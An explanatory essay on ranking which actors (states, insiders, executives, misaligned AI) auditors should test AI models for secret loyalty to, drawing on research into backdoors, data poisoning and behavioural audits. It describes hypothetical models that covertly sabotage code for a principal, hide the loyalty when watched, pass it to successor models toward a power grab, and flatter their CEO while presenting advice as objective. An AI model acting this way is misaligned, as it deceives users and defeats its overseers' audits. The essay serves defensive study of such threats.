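# Which actors to test AI models for secret loyalty to: ranking nation-states, insiders and misaligned AI

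## What is a secretly loyal AI model?

A secretly loyal AI model is one that somebody has deliberately shaped to advance a particular actor's interests, without telling the people who run, check or use it. In an invented example, a company sells a coding model to programmers in forty countries, and the model writes sound code for nearly all of them. When a request comes from a ministry or an arms supplier in a country that one government regards as a rival, the code still runs and passes its tests, but it sometimes has a flaw that an intruder could use. No single customer sees enough of the pattern to become suspicious, and the company knows nothing about it.

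The government in this story is the *principal*, the actor whose interests the model serves. The *attacker* is whoever installed the loyalty. The two can be the same, but an engineer recruited by a foreign service would be an attacker working for someone else's benefit. Much of the worry concerns *data poisoning*, which means tampering with training data to change what a model learns, but someone with enough access could also alter a model's standing instructions or replace the model. To look for a loyalty, the company might run a *behavioural audit*, which searches for hidden dispositions by observing what the model does in chosen situations. Here an auditor could submit the same programming task twice, once in the name of the rival ministry and once in the name of a neutral one, and compare the code.

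Much of this vocabulary comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML. They distinguish secret loyalties from overt ones, such as a preference that a developer writes into its public specification of how a model should behave. Critics, customers and governments can see an overt loyalty and push back. Because secret loyalties are designed to avoid that pressure, Kwon and colleagues think technical defences are needed against them.

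They also distinguish secret loyalty from misalignment that emerges in training. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and usually nobody put those goals there. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* addresses the objection that safety researchers have worried about AI with hidden goals for a decade. Kwon and colleagues answer that a secret loyalty is to someone in particular, which gives defenders something definite to look for. The requirement of intent makes some cases hard to classify. For example, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which xAI called unintended.

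### How widely a loyalty activates, and how freely the model acts

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions, which are summarised in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. At the narrow end, the hidden behaviour is switched on by a *trigger*, which is a word, signal or situation chosen by the attacker. At the wide end, the model continuously assesses its situation for chances to help the principal. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from a single act that the attacker fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful.

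Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built two of the three examples that best show the range. One was an ordinary *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An odd sentence about a sunset made the model declare its love for a certain politician. This example is narrow on both dimensions because the attacker had chosen both the trigger and the response.

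Their other model had what they call a narrow secret loyalty to the same politician. It encouraged users to commit extreme acts, including political violence, when a conversation showed that they held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on. In other conversations it nearly always behaved like a normal assistant. The model had to recognise a type of person and situation rather than a fixed phrase, and it had to find its own words for the encouragement, though the type of action stayed the same. This puts it partway along the activation dimension and less far along the other.

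The broadest kind of secretly loyal model aims to advance its principal's interests all the time, with no trigger, and uses everything it understands about its circumstances to do so. Published experiments have not produced such a model. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes the projects the two supervise on that research training programme, still includes as a question for new researchers how broad a range of situations can activate the loyalty in a deliberately built model, and how broad a range of actions the model can take.

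A secret loyalty can be very narrow in when it activates but very wide in how it acts. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), describes a loyalty that lies dormant until the model meets a password and then pursues a hidden goal with full discretion. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* places the most worrying cases at the far end of either dimension, so the need for a password offers little reassurance.

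Under this scheme, a backdoor that serves someone counts as a very narrow secret loyalty. Kwon had used the term more strictly a few months earlier, for models that have a goal. The case for testing for each actor separately depends mainly on this stricter definition.

### A goal in place of a behaviour

Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, published on the forum LessWrong on 12 February 2026, distinguishes secret loyalties from backdoors mainly by what the attacker specifies. Someone planting a backdoor chooses both the behaviour and its trigger, such as inserting a particular vulnerability whenever a certain string appears. With a secret loyalty, the attacker specifies only a goal, roughly "advance X's interests", and leaves the model to work out the behaviour. To do that, the model has to represent who X is and what X wants, recognise opportunities to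 act, judge whether acting is too risky, and choose a suitable action.

This undermines a family of detection methods. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, computes, for each label a classifier can output, the smallest change that would make the classifier assign that label to arbitrary inputs. A backdoored label stands out because its trigger is a shortcut, so an unusually small change is enough. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the harm in advance. Attackers have since developed triggers that vary from input to input, and others that depend on meaning instead of exact wording, but all of them still require the attacker to tie a cue to a behaviour during training.

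A loyalty in the full sense may have no such tie. The invented coding model might sabotage one request and handle a nearly identical one honestly the next day, because something suggested that a reviewer was watching. Kwon concludes that there may be no fixed trigger to find, and that defenders should look for signs of the goal itself. Deliberation could be one such sign, because a model that decides against acting has still considered whether to act, and methods that inspect its internal workings might detect that. He concedes that such methods are aspirational for now. He also allows that the distinction blurs, since a model could learn to write out a goal as text and then follow that text. If a loyalty does have a password, defenders could still find it in principle.

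Kwon also expects a loyalty to be harder to install than a backdoor. He cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 malicious documents could backdoor language models of up to 13 billion parameters, and argues that a goal which must carry over to unfamiliar situations should take a good deal more. One commenter on the post strongly disagreed, arguing that a short prompt or a little training would be enough because a capable model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how a covert supporter would behave. Models have read a vast amount of text by propagandists, advertisers and other people with hidden agendas. Kwon agreed that the model doesn't need to be taught this knowledge, but he thinks a robust disposition to act on it is hard to instil through data alone. He left open how much harder it would be.

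Lamerton and Roger's experiment, which came three months later, gives Kwon some support. Their backdoor fired every time after fewer than 900 training examples. Their narrow loyalty took about 60,000 examples and then activated in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it. The real gap is probably smaller than the raw numbers suggest, because some of the 60,000 examples served to keep the loyalty narrow. A version trained without them reached 77% but misfired much more often. The experiment also used fairly small open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and the commenter's argument gets stronger as models know more.

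The disagreement affects which actors to test for. If installing a loyalty takes a lot of data, access or skill, serious attackers will mostly be organisations that have those things, and it makes sense to concentrate on them. If a modest amount of training is enough, many more people could do it.

### The advice to prioritise by threat model

Kwon bases the recommendation about whom to test for on a difference between triggers and principals. A trigger could be almost anything, so nobody can list them all, but the principals for whom someone might plausibly build a loyal model form a large but finite list, including nation-states, major corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations and AI developers. An auditor can therefore at least pose a well-defined question, such as whether a model is loyal to a particular government.

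Testing a model for a suspected loyalty takes a lot of work. An auditor can check a suspected trigger by entering it and reading the output, but checking a suspected loyalty requires observing the model across many different contexts and separating systematic favouritism from noise. Auditors can't run this check for every possible loyalty, so they have to prioritize. Kwon's recommendation is "Prioritize by threat model: Sophisticated actors (nation-states, insider threats, misaligned AI)". He then asks for "especially thorough behavioral audits for the principals most likely to appear in catastrophic scenarios".

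Lamerton and Roger reach similar advice from the number of conversations their own tests require. An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the activation condition has to try every pairing of the two, and they suggest about 20 automated test conversations for each pairing. With 50 *candidate principals* (actors that defenders consider worth testing a model for loyalty to) and 50 possible conditions, for example, the auditor would have to test 2,500 pairings in 50,000 conversations for a single model. They call brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of possibilities computationally prohibitive. That presumably depends on the auditor's budget, and a large developer might manage 50,000 conversations. But the total grows with every extra actor and condition, and it doesn't include the work of people reading the doubtful transcripts.

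Kwon's advice is brief, given how much work it would direct. He does not rank the three classes or explain why he chose them over the corporations and terrorist organisations he listed earlier. He also confuses attackers, who install a loyalty, with principals, whom the loyalty serves. Davidson's note, which Kwon cites at the start of his post, lists nearly the same three (a foreign power, an insider and a misaligned AI system), but as possible *attackers*. An *insider* is anyone with legitimate access to a developer's systems, from an engineer to the chief executive, and may well install a loyalty for someone else. A behavioural audit of the kind Kwon proposes tests for the principal, so knowing that insiders are the most likely attackers does not settle which names should go into the test.

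### Why catastrophe depends on successor models

In this literature, "catastrophic" nearly always refers to AI that builds its own successors. Davidson, in Forethought's note, believes that these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. In his scenario, AI takes over nearly all of a company's research, and a secretly loyal model among the systems doing that work tampers with the development of the next models so that they share its loyalty. Eventually all the company's superintelligent systems are loyal to the same hidden principal, and together they seize power. In an earlier version, from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a chief executive starts the process by directing an AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal, and it ends with military systems that stage a coup.

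Kwon focuses on loyalties that pass from a compromised model to its successors, because the model an attacker can compromise today is probably not the one that will be in use when AI systems hold substantial power. A model that was already extremely capable and highly autonomous could act decisively by itself, but Kwon sets that case aside because he expects attackers to insert loyalties earlier. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds two other capabilities that could make a loyalty catastrophic, superhuman persuasion and control of physical systems such as robots, but predicts that automated research will come first.

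Nobody has shown a loyalty passing down such a chain. It would have to survive any further training by the developer and reach the next model largely intact. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* raises the possibility that training for loyalty to Kim Jong Un produces a model that favours authoritarian governments in general, which would expose the loyalty. It treats this as a minor obstacle, because the loyalties in existing experiments behaved as intended. Those experiments covered a fondness for one country and the narrow loyalty to a politician, each over a single round of training. Even the loyalty to the politician weakened in unfamiliar situations. When an automated auditor given both the principal and the condition tried to trigger it, Lamerton and Roger saw it in only 40% to 50% of conversations with their three main models. These results don't show that a much broader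 goal would survive several generations of copying, though more capable models may also be better at passing it on.

A secretly loyal model can help its principal in more small ways than anyone could list. But as Kwon points out, it can pass its loyalty to a successor only by affecting the development process, through the training data, the stored model, or the instructions and design decisions that shape the next version. Defenders can restrict and monitor those points, provided that the AI systems doing the monitoring are not themselves compromised.

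Tying catastrophe to successors also favors testing for loyalty to actors who could access a leading developer's training process around the time that AI does most of the research. The government behind the hypothetical coding model might not have that access, but its model could still do serious damage.

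## Who could such a model be serving?

Few actors have both a motive to make a leading AI model secretly loyal to them and the means to tamper with one. This is the main argument that defenders can list the possible principals, though they could never list the possible triggers. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a principal as having both the motive and the means, and gives governments, companies and the executives of AI developers as examples. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* has a narrower list: employees of AI companies, government officials and other people in the supply chain. A goal that an AI acquired by accident, by contrast, could be anything, such as making paperclips or staples, so an auditor looking for one has no list to work from.

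The argument has a gap, because only the attacker, not the principal, needs a reason and the means. An engineer could make a model loyal to a preacher or a film star who knows nothing about it, and Lamerton and Roger needed no help from the politician their models served. So a short list of capable attackers gives a short list of principals only if attackers mostly work for themselves or for whoever recruited them. Most probably do, but an admirer could still choose a principal whom nobody would find by asking who has the means.

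### Twenty-five names, or two thousand

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), Dave Banerjee, who studies how to protect AI systems from tampering, counts about 25 high-priority principals whom a model might secretly serve. They are senior officials in adversarial states (China, Russia, North Korea and Iran), senior officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse a secretly loyal model, and chief executives and other senior executives of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to the training systems would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 low-priority people. He considers either number small enough to manage.

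These figures are one researcher's judgement, and he gives neither names nor a method. Twenty-five looks low for the categories it covers. Four adversarial states, the United States and five AI companies are already ten organisations, which leaves two or three people for each and nobody for America's allies. The figure makes more sense if he is counting only the people at the very top. That might be enough for a state, since a test for loyalty to China's leader would use many of the same situations as a test for loyalty to the Chinese state.

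The total also depends on which kinds of actor Banerjee leaves out. Kwon's original list included terrorist organisations and major corporations of every sort, while Banerjee's categories omit terrorists and all corporations except AI companies. Yet Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, count terrorist organisations among four kinds of attacker, and rate them moderately likely to try, though less likely than a state to succeed. They leave out cybercriminals because ransomware and theft pay better, but they describe one way to profit from a compromised model: give it an unduly favourable view of certain shares, buy them, and wait for investors who rely on the model to push up the price. They doubt that the returns would justify the effort, partly because nobody can predict how far a model's opinion will move real trades. That seems right for now, but it could change if investors hand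 more decisions to a few models.

Whether Banerjee's numbers are manageable depends on how many conversations each test takes. At the rate that Lamerton and Roger suggest, and with 50 possible activation conditions, testing for 25 principals would take 25,000 conversations per model. Testing for the technical insiders would add between half a million and two million. A large developer could probably test every important model for the shorter list, but covering the insiders would require a kind of test that uses far fewer resources.

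### Attackers and beneficiaries

The three classes in Kwon's advice (nation-states, insiders and misaligned AI) don't directly provide the names of actors to test for. The table lists who installs the loyalty separately from who benefits.

| Case | Attacker | Principal | Whom to name in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state acts for itself | The state's intelligence service | The state or its leader | The state and its leader |
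| An employee acts for a state | The employee | The state or its leader | The state and its leader, not the employee |
| An executive acts for himself | The executive | The executive | The executive, separately from the company |
| An AI acts for its own goals | The AI | The AI itself, or nobody | Unclear |
| An employee acts for a cause | The employee | The cause, or its leader | The leader, if there is one |

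A nation-state can be the attacker, the principal or both, whereas "insider" describes only how an attacker gets access. Banerjee and Aarne count foreign recruits, ideologues and people with personal grievances as insiders, and note that the category overlaps with nation-states when an intelligence service recruits the insider. A foreign recruit would want the model to serve a government and an ideologue would want it to serve a cause, but someone with a grievance might only want to hurt the company. In that case the model might have no principal and just do its job worse.

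Misaligned AI overlaps with the other classes too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats a misaligned model inside a government agency much like a human insider. A reader of *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggested a stranger case, in which a chief executive makes a deal with a misaligned model. While the deal lasted, the model would in effect be secretly loyal to the executive, though nobody had trained it to be.

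To test a model for loyalty to an insider, an auditor needs to know which insider. Lamerton and Roger told some of their automated auditors only that the model might favour a specific actor. They gave others the principal's name, so those auditors could look for circumstances in which the model would help that person. Detection improved when auditors had the name but remained poor overall.

Naming a suspect also lets the auditor make comparisons. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes testing each principal in situations where its interests are at stake, alongside *matched controls*, which are the same tests with a comparable actor in place of the suspected principal. Without a suspect, the auditor doesn't know whose interests to put at stake or which actors are comparable. Suppose that a foreign service had recruited an engineer to compromise the invented coding model from earlier.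 Testing the model for loyalty to the engineer would find nothing, but the flawed code might turn up in a test for loyalty to the foreign government.

Developers can still use the list of attackers to decide whose access to restrict and monitor for security. For example, requiring several people to approve a change to the training data makes tampering harder, whoever the principal is.

### Principals that are hard to list

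An attacker who expects defenders to test for loyalty to specific, named principals can choose one that nobody would think to name. A government might make the model loyal to a shipping company or foundation that it controls, and the model might then treat the government itself like any other. But the commenter who told Kwon that loyalties would be easy to install thought that, without extra training, the model's behaviour would be a little less predictable if the principal were obscure, such as a fictional pipefitters' union in Birmingham. An attacker using an unknown front would probably have to teach the model what the front is and what it wants, which would leave more evidence for defenders to find in the training data. The same applies to most of Banerjee's technical insiders, since few of them are famous.

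A principal can also be an office. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the US presidency as an example, alongside an individual, Vladimir Putin. A model loyal to the presidency would switch its support to the new president after an election, without further training. An auditor who then tested it for loyalty to the previous president would find none.

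Models can favour whoever holds a position even when no attacker is involved. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports tests of eight frontier models from different laboratories, in which a model reported to a chief executive and advised on an investment. Reporting to the executive was enough to bias the model's recommendation towards the executive's personal incentives, even though the executive's pay had no direct bearing on the investment's merits. The model often presented the result as objective business advice. This bias isn't a secret loyalty, because nobody deliberately put it there, but it makes secret loyalties harder to identify. If a model favours its own chief executive, an auditor has to check whether it would do the same for anyone in that job. One way is to vary the person's name and job separately.

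Some attackers might want a model to promote a cause that has no leader. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* does not count this as loyalty and considers it unlikely, for two reasons. Few of the people able to tamper with a model's training are committed to a deeply unpopular ideology, while many are self-interested. Attackers would also find it hard to put all of their values into a model when they can't fully state them, and easier to make the model serve a person and let it work out what that person wants.

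The first reason applies only to deeply unpopular causes. A religious or nationalist movement might have many supporters inside AI companies, and Banerjee and Aarne count ideologically motivated employees among their insiders. They are less worried about a model with a general political slant, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. That would not work if the slant appeared only after a trigger. If a cause has no leader to name, an auditor could compare how the model treats opposing positions.

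Allied governments are easy to name but numerous. NATO alone has more than thirty members, and two officials from each would make a longer list than Banerjee's high-priority one. Most of these governments probably have neither the access nor a strong enough reason to plant a secret loyalty, so a defender could leave many of them out. Which governments count as allies also depends on who draws up the list. A European ministry that buys an American model has a reason to put the US government near the top, but an American agency might prefer not to list it at all.

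The developer belongs on the list too, but a positive result for the developer is harder to interpret than one for a foreign government, because a model could become loyal to its maker by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that this loyalty is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, that training might happen to reward it, and that people and fictional characters in the training data are often loyal to their creators. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones could be mistaken for them. The more prominent a principal is in the training data, the less a loyalty to that principal proves about who put it there. Loyalty to an obscure engineer would be much harder to explain as an accident, particularly if the model carefully hid it.

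### Serving whoever holds the password

A loyal model may need a way to recognise its principal, because the principal's interests change and anyone could claim to be the principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a model might rely on a password, on knowledge only the principal should have, or on clues in the principal's writing. If it relies on a password alone, it may end up serving whoever knows the password. A rival who stole the password could take over the model, and an auditor who knew who the original principal was would no longer know whom the model was helping.

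Davidson describes a simpler attack that needs no principal. A password removes the model's safeguards, and the model then obeys whatever instructions follow. An earlier post by Banerjee, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, excludes such models from its definition, as well as openly loyal ones, so his counts of principals presumably leave them out too. Davidson considers the password attack much less worrying than a full secret loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against. An insider could also use the obedient model to make later models secretly loyal.

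The real attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite was closer to this simpler kind. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text let users get past the model's safeguards. No particular principal benefited. The attacker acted alone and would not have appeared on a list of hostile governments and company executives.

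This case weakens the claim that few people have the means, at least for simple backdoors. But Banerjee and Aarne think it unclear whether anyone could install a sophisticated loyalty by poisoning public data, since an outsider can't control which documents survive the developer's filters or what the model learns from them. Still, they expect AI tools to give moderately skilled attackers capabilities that once required a state's resources. If that happens, there will be more plausible attackers, and there may be more principals too.

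Finding a password doesn't prove an attack either. Some researchers deliberately build models that release privileged knowledge only to users with the right credential. Li and Kim (2026), in *Retire the "Positive Backdoor" Label*, argue that nobody should assume such designs are secure by default, even if their purpose is protective, and that developers should support any claim of protection with rigorous tests, including for harmlessness and robustness. An auditor who found a hidden credential would therefore have to determine who put it there and what it unlocks.

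Passwords also make auditing harder when the model does have a principal. An auditor might suspect the right government and still find nothing, because the loyalty is dormant during the test. Kwon admits that listing principals helps less here, though he thinks auditing models while they are in use would help.

### What an incomplete list is good for

Kwon concedes that testing for loyalty to each actor on even a short list takes a lot of resources. An auditor still has to rank the actors by how likely and how harmful each loyalty would be, but testing for the highest-ranked ones first is better than searching for hidden goals of any kind.

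Testing for a partial list of principals can also reveal loyalty to some that aren't on it. If a foundation is a front for a government, the two will want many of the same things, so a test built around the government's interests could expose a loyalty to the foundation, even if the government's name has no effect on the model. If testing for the obvious principals pushes attackers towards obscure ones, they will probably have to do more training and take a greater risk of discovery.

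For principals that nobody has thought of, Kwon suggests starting with general checks that don't require naming a principal. These would look for unusual internal activity or unexpected abilities, and auditors would then test the models that stood out for loyalty to each listed principal. This would save a lot of expensive testing, but a well-hidden loyalty might pass the general checks, so it is probably worth testing for loyalty to the highest-priority principals even when a model looks normal.

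## How can candidates be ranked by likelihood and harm?

A ranking has to compare actors as different as a foreign intelligence service, a chief executive and a resentful engineer. Banerjee and Aarne compare four kinds of attacker by motive, technical skill, resources, access and the penalty they would face if the attack were discovered. The table summarizes their entries and includes their verdict on each attacker.

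| Attacker | Motive | Skill | Resources | Access | Penalty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | Rivalry, intelligence, sabotage | Very high | Few limits on budget | Hacking, recruited insiders, suppliers | Diplomatic costs, perhaps sanctions | Most likely |
| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, grievance | High | One person's access and expertise | Direct access to training systems and data | Prosecution | Moderately likely |
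| Misaligned AI | Goals that emerged in training | Depends on the model | Depends on where it runs | Direct access to training systems and data | Retraining, modification or shutdown | A threat in the near future |
| Terrorist organisation | Political agenda, military advantage | Moderate | Tight limits on budget and expertise | Public training data | Military retaliation, prosecution | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |

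States rank highest on most of these factors. They have strong motives and plenty of money. If discovered, they would face diplomatic trouble, whereas an employee could go to prison. But states still have to ration their efforts. A state has a limited stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) and may not want to use one on a minor target. Banerjee and Aarne would worry about states most in an AI arms race between the United States and China.

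Insiders have far fewer resources than states, but they already have the access a state would have to obtain. Anyone can put text on the public web and hope that a developer trains on it, but the later stages of training mostly use private data, which outsiders usually can't reach. Developers may also check that data less carefully because they expect attacks to come from the web. The main deterrent for insiders is prosecution. US economic espionage law clearly applies to an employee who acts for a foreign government. But as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether computer-crime law covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the company gave them.

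The insider row in the table fits an engineer better than a chief executive. The motives it lists are ideology, foreign recruitment and grievance, and it assumes the resources of one person. Banerjee and Aarne say executives need particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as company business and influence internal reviews. An executive seeking personal power would also have a different motive and a whole company's resources, so a ranking should probably score executives separately.

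Misaligned AI gets no rating for likelihood. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models probably lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to tamper with a successor, but that models may soon acquire all three. This assessment depends almost entirely on what models can do, so it will go out of date faster than the assessments of other actors.

### Why terrorists and criminals rank lower

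Terrorists might want to slant a popular model towards their cause or make American military drones malfunction. But their small budgets and limited skills mostly restrict them to crude poisoning of public data, which developers can detect more easily than an attack by an insider.

Souly and colleagues' experiment used 250 malicious documents. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a developer's filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant a thousand times as many, or about 250,000 documents of the same length. They use the calculation to show how accurate filters need to be, since even that quantity would be a tiny fraction of the training data for a very large model. It is still a lot for a small group to place without anyone noticing, and success might produce only a simple backdoor.

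Criminals don't appear in the table because they would gain little, and using a model to move share prices might attract regulators' attention. A criminal group could carry out an attack for a paying client, but the model would then serve the client, so the client's name is the one to test for.

### Likelihood and harm are different questions

None of the five factors measures how much damage a successful attack would do. The penalties in the table are those the attacker would face, and the verdicts are about how likely an attack is. Those verdicts cover every kind of tampering, including sabotage that only makes a model less capable, so a state could be the most likely attacker overall without being the most likely to install a secret loyalty.

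In his May 2026 post, Banerjee considers only secret loyalties, and he worries most about the leaders of AI companies and about states. He reasons that leaders have both access and authority, and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. He also expects several states to have people inside the leading companies by the time AI automates AI research. He is particularly concerned that a loyalty could help a small group seize power. An executive might be much less likely than a state to try this, but still deserve as much attention if the executive's attempt would be harder to stop.

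One way to take both questions into account is to multiply four estimates:

*chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × chance that other defences miss it × harm*

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the second is the chance that an attacker who tries will succeed. The third matters because a loyalty test is most useful where nothing else, such as a data filter or an access log, would reveal the attack. Harm is scored from 0 to 10. All the numbers in the following table are invented.

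| Attacker | Attempt | Success | Missed by other defences | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.24 |
| Executive | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Junior insider | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Terrorist group | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.0036 |

The executive and the state have the same score, although the executive is only one-sixth as likely to try. An attempt by the executive is three times as likely to succeed, somewhat more likely to escape notice, and a little more harmful. Together, these differences exactly offset its lower likelihood of trying. The terrorist group is as likely to try as the state, but its score is about 1/67 of the state's.

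The tie between the executive and the state is easily broken. If the chance that the executive tries is 0.1 instead of 0.05, his score doubles to 0.48, well above the state's. If it is 0.025, his score is half the state's. It's hard to imagine what evidence would let anyone choose between those figures. The company's defences can also change the order. Suppose people whom the executive can't dismiss must approve every change to training data, and this cuts the chance that other defences miss his attempt from 0.8 to 0.4. His score then falls to 0.12, so two companies with the same enemies could reasonably have different rankings.

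The bottom of the list is firmer, because a defender could be quite wrong about terrorists' intentions and still be right to put them last. Even if the terrorist group were certain to try, its score would rise only to 0.012, less than a third of the junior insider's. If its likelihood of trying stayed the same, its chance of success would have to be about eleven times higher to match the junior insider's score.

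These scores are for attackers, but a test checks for loyalty to a specific principal. If half of the junior insiders who might attempt an attack work for the state in the example, half of their score (0.02) should count towards testing for loyalty to that state. That raises the state's score to 0.26 and breaks the tie. But the state's original figures may already include attacks through recruited employees, and adding the 0.02 would then count those attacks twice. Whoever makes the estimates needs to decide at the start which row recruited employees belong in.

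### What established risk assessment adds

Splitting a risk into parts like this is ordinary practice in computer security. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US standards agency NIST wrote mainly for federal bodies, describes this approach. An organisation estimates how likely an attack is to begin and how likely it is to cause harm once begun, then combines the two into an overall likelihood. It assesses the size of the harm separately.

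NIST bases the likelihood of a hostile attack on the attacker's intent, capability and targeting. Intent and capability correspond roughly to motive, skill and resources in Banerjee and Aarne's table. The table has no column for targeting, which is how specifically the attacker is aiming at a particular organisation. A state determined to corrupt an American model might choose one developer over another because its security is weaker or because the Pentagon uses its models more. A single ranking for the whole industry would hide such differences.

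NIST also wants every estimate of likelihood to refer to a definite period, such as the next year or the time until some milestone. The period matters for secret loyalties because Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI systems can carry out AI research. A 30% chance that a state attempts an attack within a year is a different claim from a 30% chance that it does so before AI automates most research. Two experts who disagree about the number may only have different periods in mind.

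The guide does not prescribe a formula for combining the estimates. It compares three ways of expressing them, and each has a drawback here. Verbal labels such as "moderate" are easy to explain, but experts can mean different things by them, and risks that share a label are hard to rank. For example, Banerjee and Aarne rate both insiders and terrorists "moderately likely", although the junior insider scores eleven times as high as the terrorist group in the invented example. Numbers allow finer comparisons, but made-up numbers look more rigorous than they are, and anyone filling in the table above would have to make up most of the numbers.

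The third option is to use numbers but sort the results into broad bands. On a scale of 100, NIST treats the difference between 70 and 71 as insignificant and the difference between 36 and 70 as significant. Broad bands seem the most sensible way to read the scores above, because the method doesn't justify a finer order. The state and the executive belong in a top band, the junior insider some way below them, and the terrorist group at the bottom.

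### Why a ranking for theft need not suit tampering

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) presents a more detailed scheme for classifying attackers. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them.

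The lowest class is an amateur effort by one person with some expertise, who spends several days and up to $1,000. In the second, a capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000. The third is equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. In the fourth, 100 specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, using a state's resources. In the highest class, 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge work for years with up to $1 billion.

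These classes could improve estimates of an attack's chance of success, because a budget and a head count are more definite than "very high" skill. They also show that "a state" covers a wide range of operations. RAND thinks that the most capable states could each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class in a year, but that only a handful of the fifth class ever take place. A defender who puts a state's chance of success at 0.2 should therefore say which class of operation they mean, and whether corrupting this developer's model would be among the state's top priorities.

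The third class includes criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. It also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise but much better access. RAND grouped them because defending against them takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures needed only partly overlap. This grouping makes sense for a company planning its security budget, but it doesn't help much in choosing whom to test for, since an executive and a terrorist group would presumably fall into the same class.

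RAND's assessment is also limited to theft, leaving out attacks on a model's integrity and the poisoning of training data. A thief has to move a very large file out of the company, which defenders may notice, while someone tampering with a model may only need to add something small. Developers also take much of their training data from public sources they don't control. A company could make it nearly impossible for an engineer to copy the weights and still let him edit the data for the next round of training.

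Motives for tampering also differ from motives for theft. An executive has little reason to steal a model his company already runs, but he might want it to be loyal to him. A criminal could use or sell a stolen model, but few people would buy a secret loyalty. Executives should therefore rank higher for tampering than for theft, and criminals lower. Most outsiders should also be less likely to succeed at tampering, because a secret loyalty has to take hold in training and then stay hidden, whereas a stolen model works at once.

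A RAND follow-up supports this caution. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) adapted the scheme to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build models. They kept the five classes of attacker but reworked the rest, identifying 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to know-how. For example, an employee can give away an important idea while chatting at a party, but not several terabytes of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the second-highest of their five security levels and its know-how only at the second-lowest. If two kinds of theft from the same company require separate assessments, tampering surely does too, and Banerjee and Aarne say it has no equivalent framework yet.

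Some of RAND's findings probably apply to secret loyalties too. Its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They agreed less about what the most capable states can do. Many of those who had worked in national security said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates of a state's chances based on public cases are likely to be too low.

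### What happens when attackers adapt

Multiplying probabilities by harm has a long history in American counterterrorism. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* describes how US homeland security came to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In the four-part score, the chance of an attempt corresponds to threat, the next two estimates together correspond to vulnerability, and harm corresponds to consequence. The method has also long drawn objections, because deliberate attacks offer little historical data for estimating probabilities and future attackers may not behave like past ones.

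The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods based on this product can lead governments to allocate their defensive resources badly. One reason he gave is that the product ignores correlations between its terms, which can reverse a ranking.

Suppose the company in the example has a 50% chance of having weak security, and the state can find out whether it does. If security is weak, the state has a 50% chance of trying and a 40% chance of succeeding when it tries. If security is strong, it has a 10% chance of trying and no chance of succeeding. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Multiplying the average chances of trying and succeeding, which are 0.3 and 0.2 as in the table, gives only 0.06. This is too low because the state mostly tries when it can succeed. With the chance corrected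 to 0.1 and the other estimates unchanged, the state's score is 0.40, well above the executive's 0.24.

The formula itself is correct, since it uses the chance of success among attempts that take place, which is about 0.33 here. But a defender who asks one expert about a government's intentions and another about the company's security, then multiplies their answers, will easily make this mistake.

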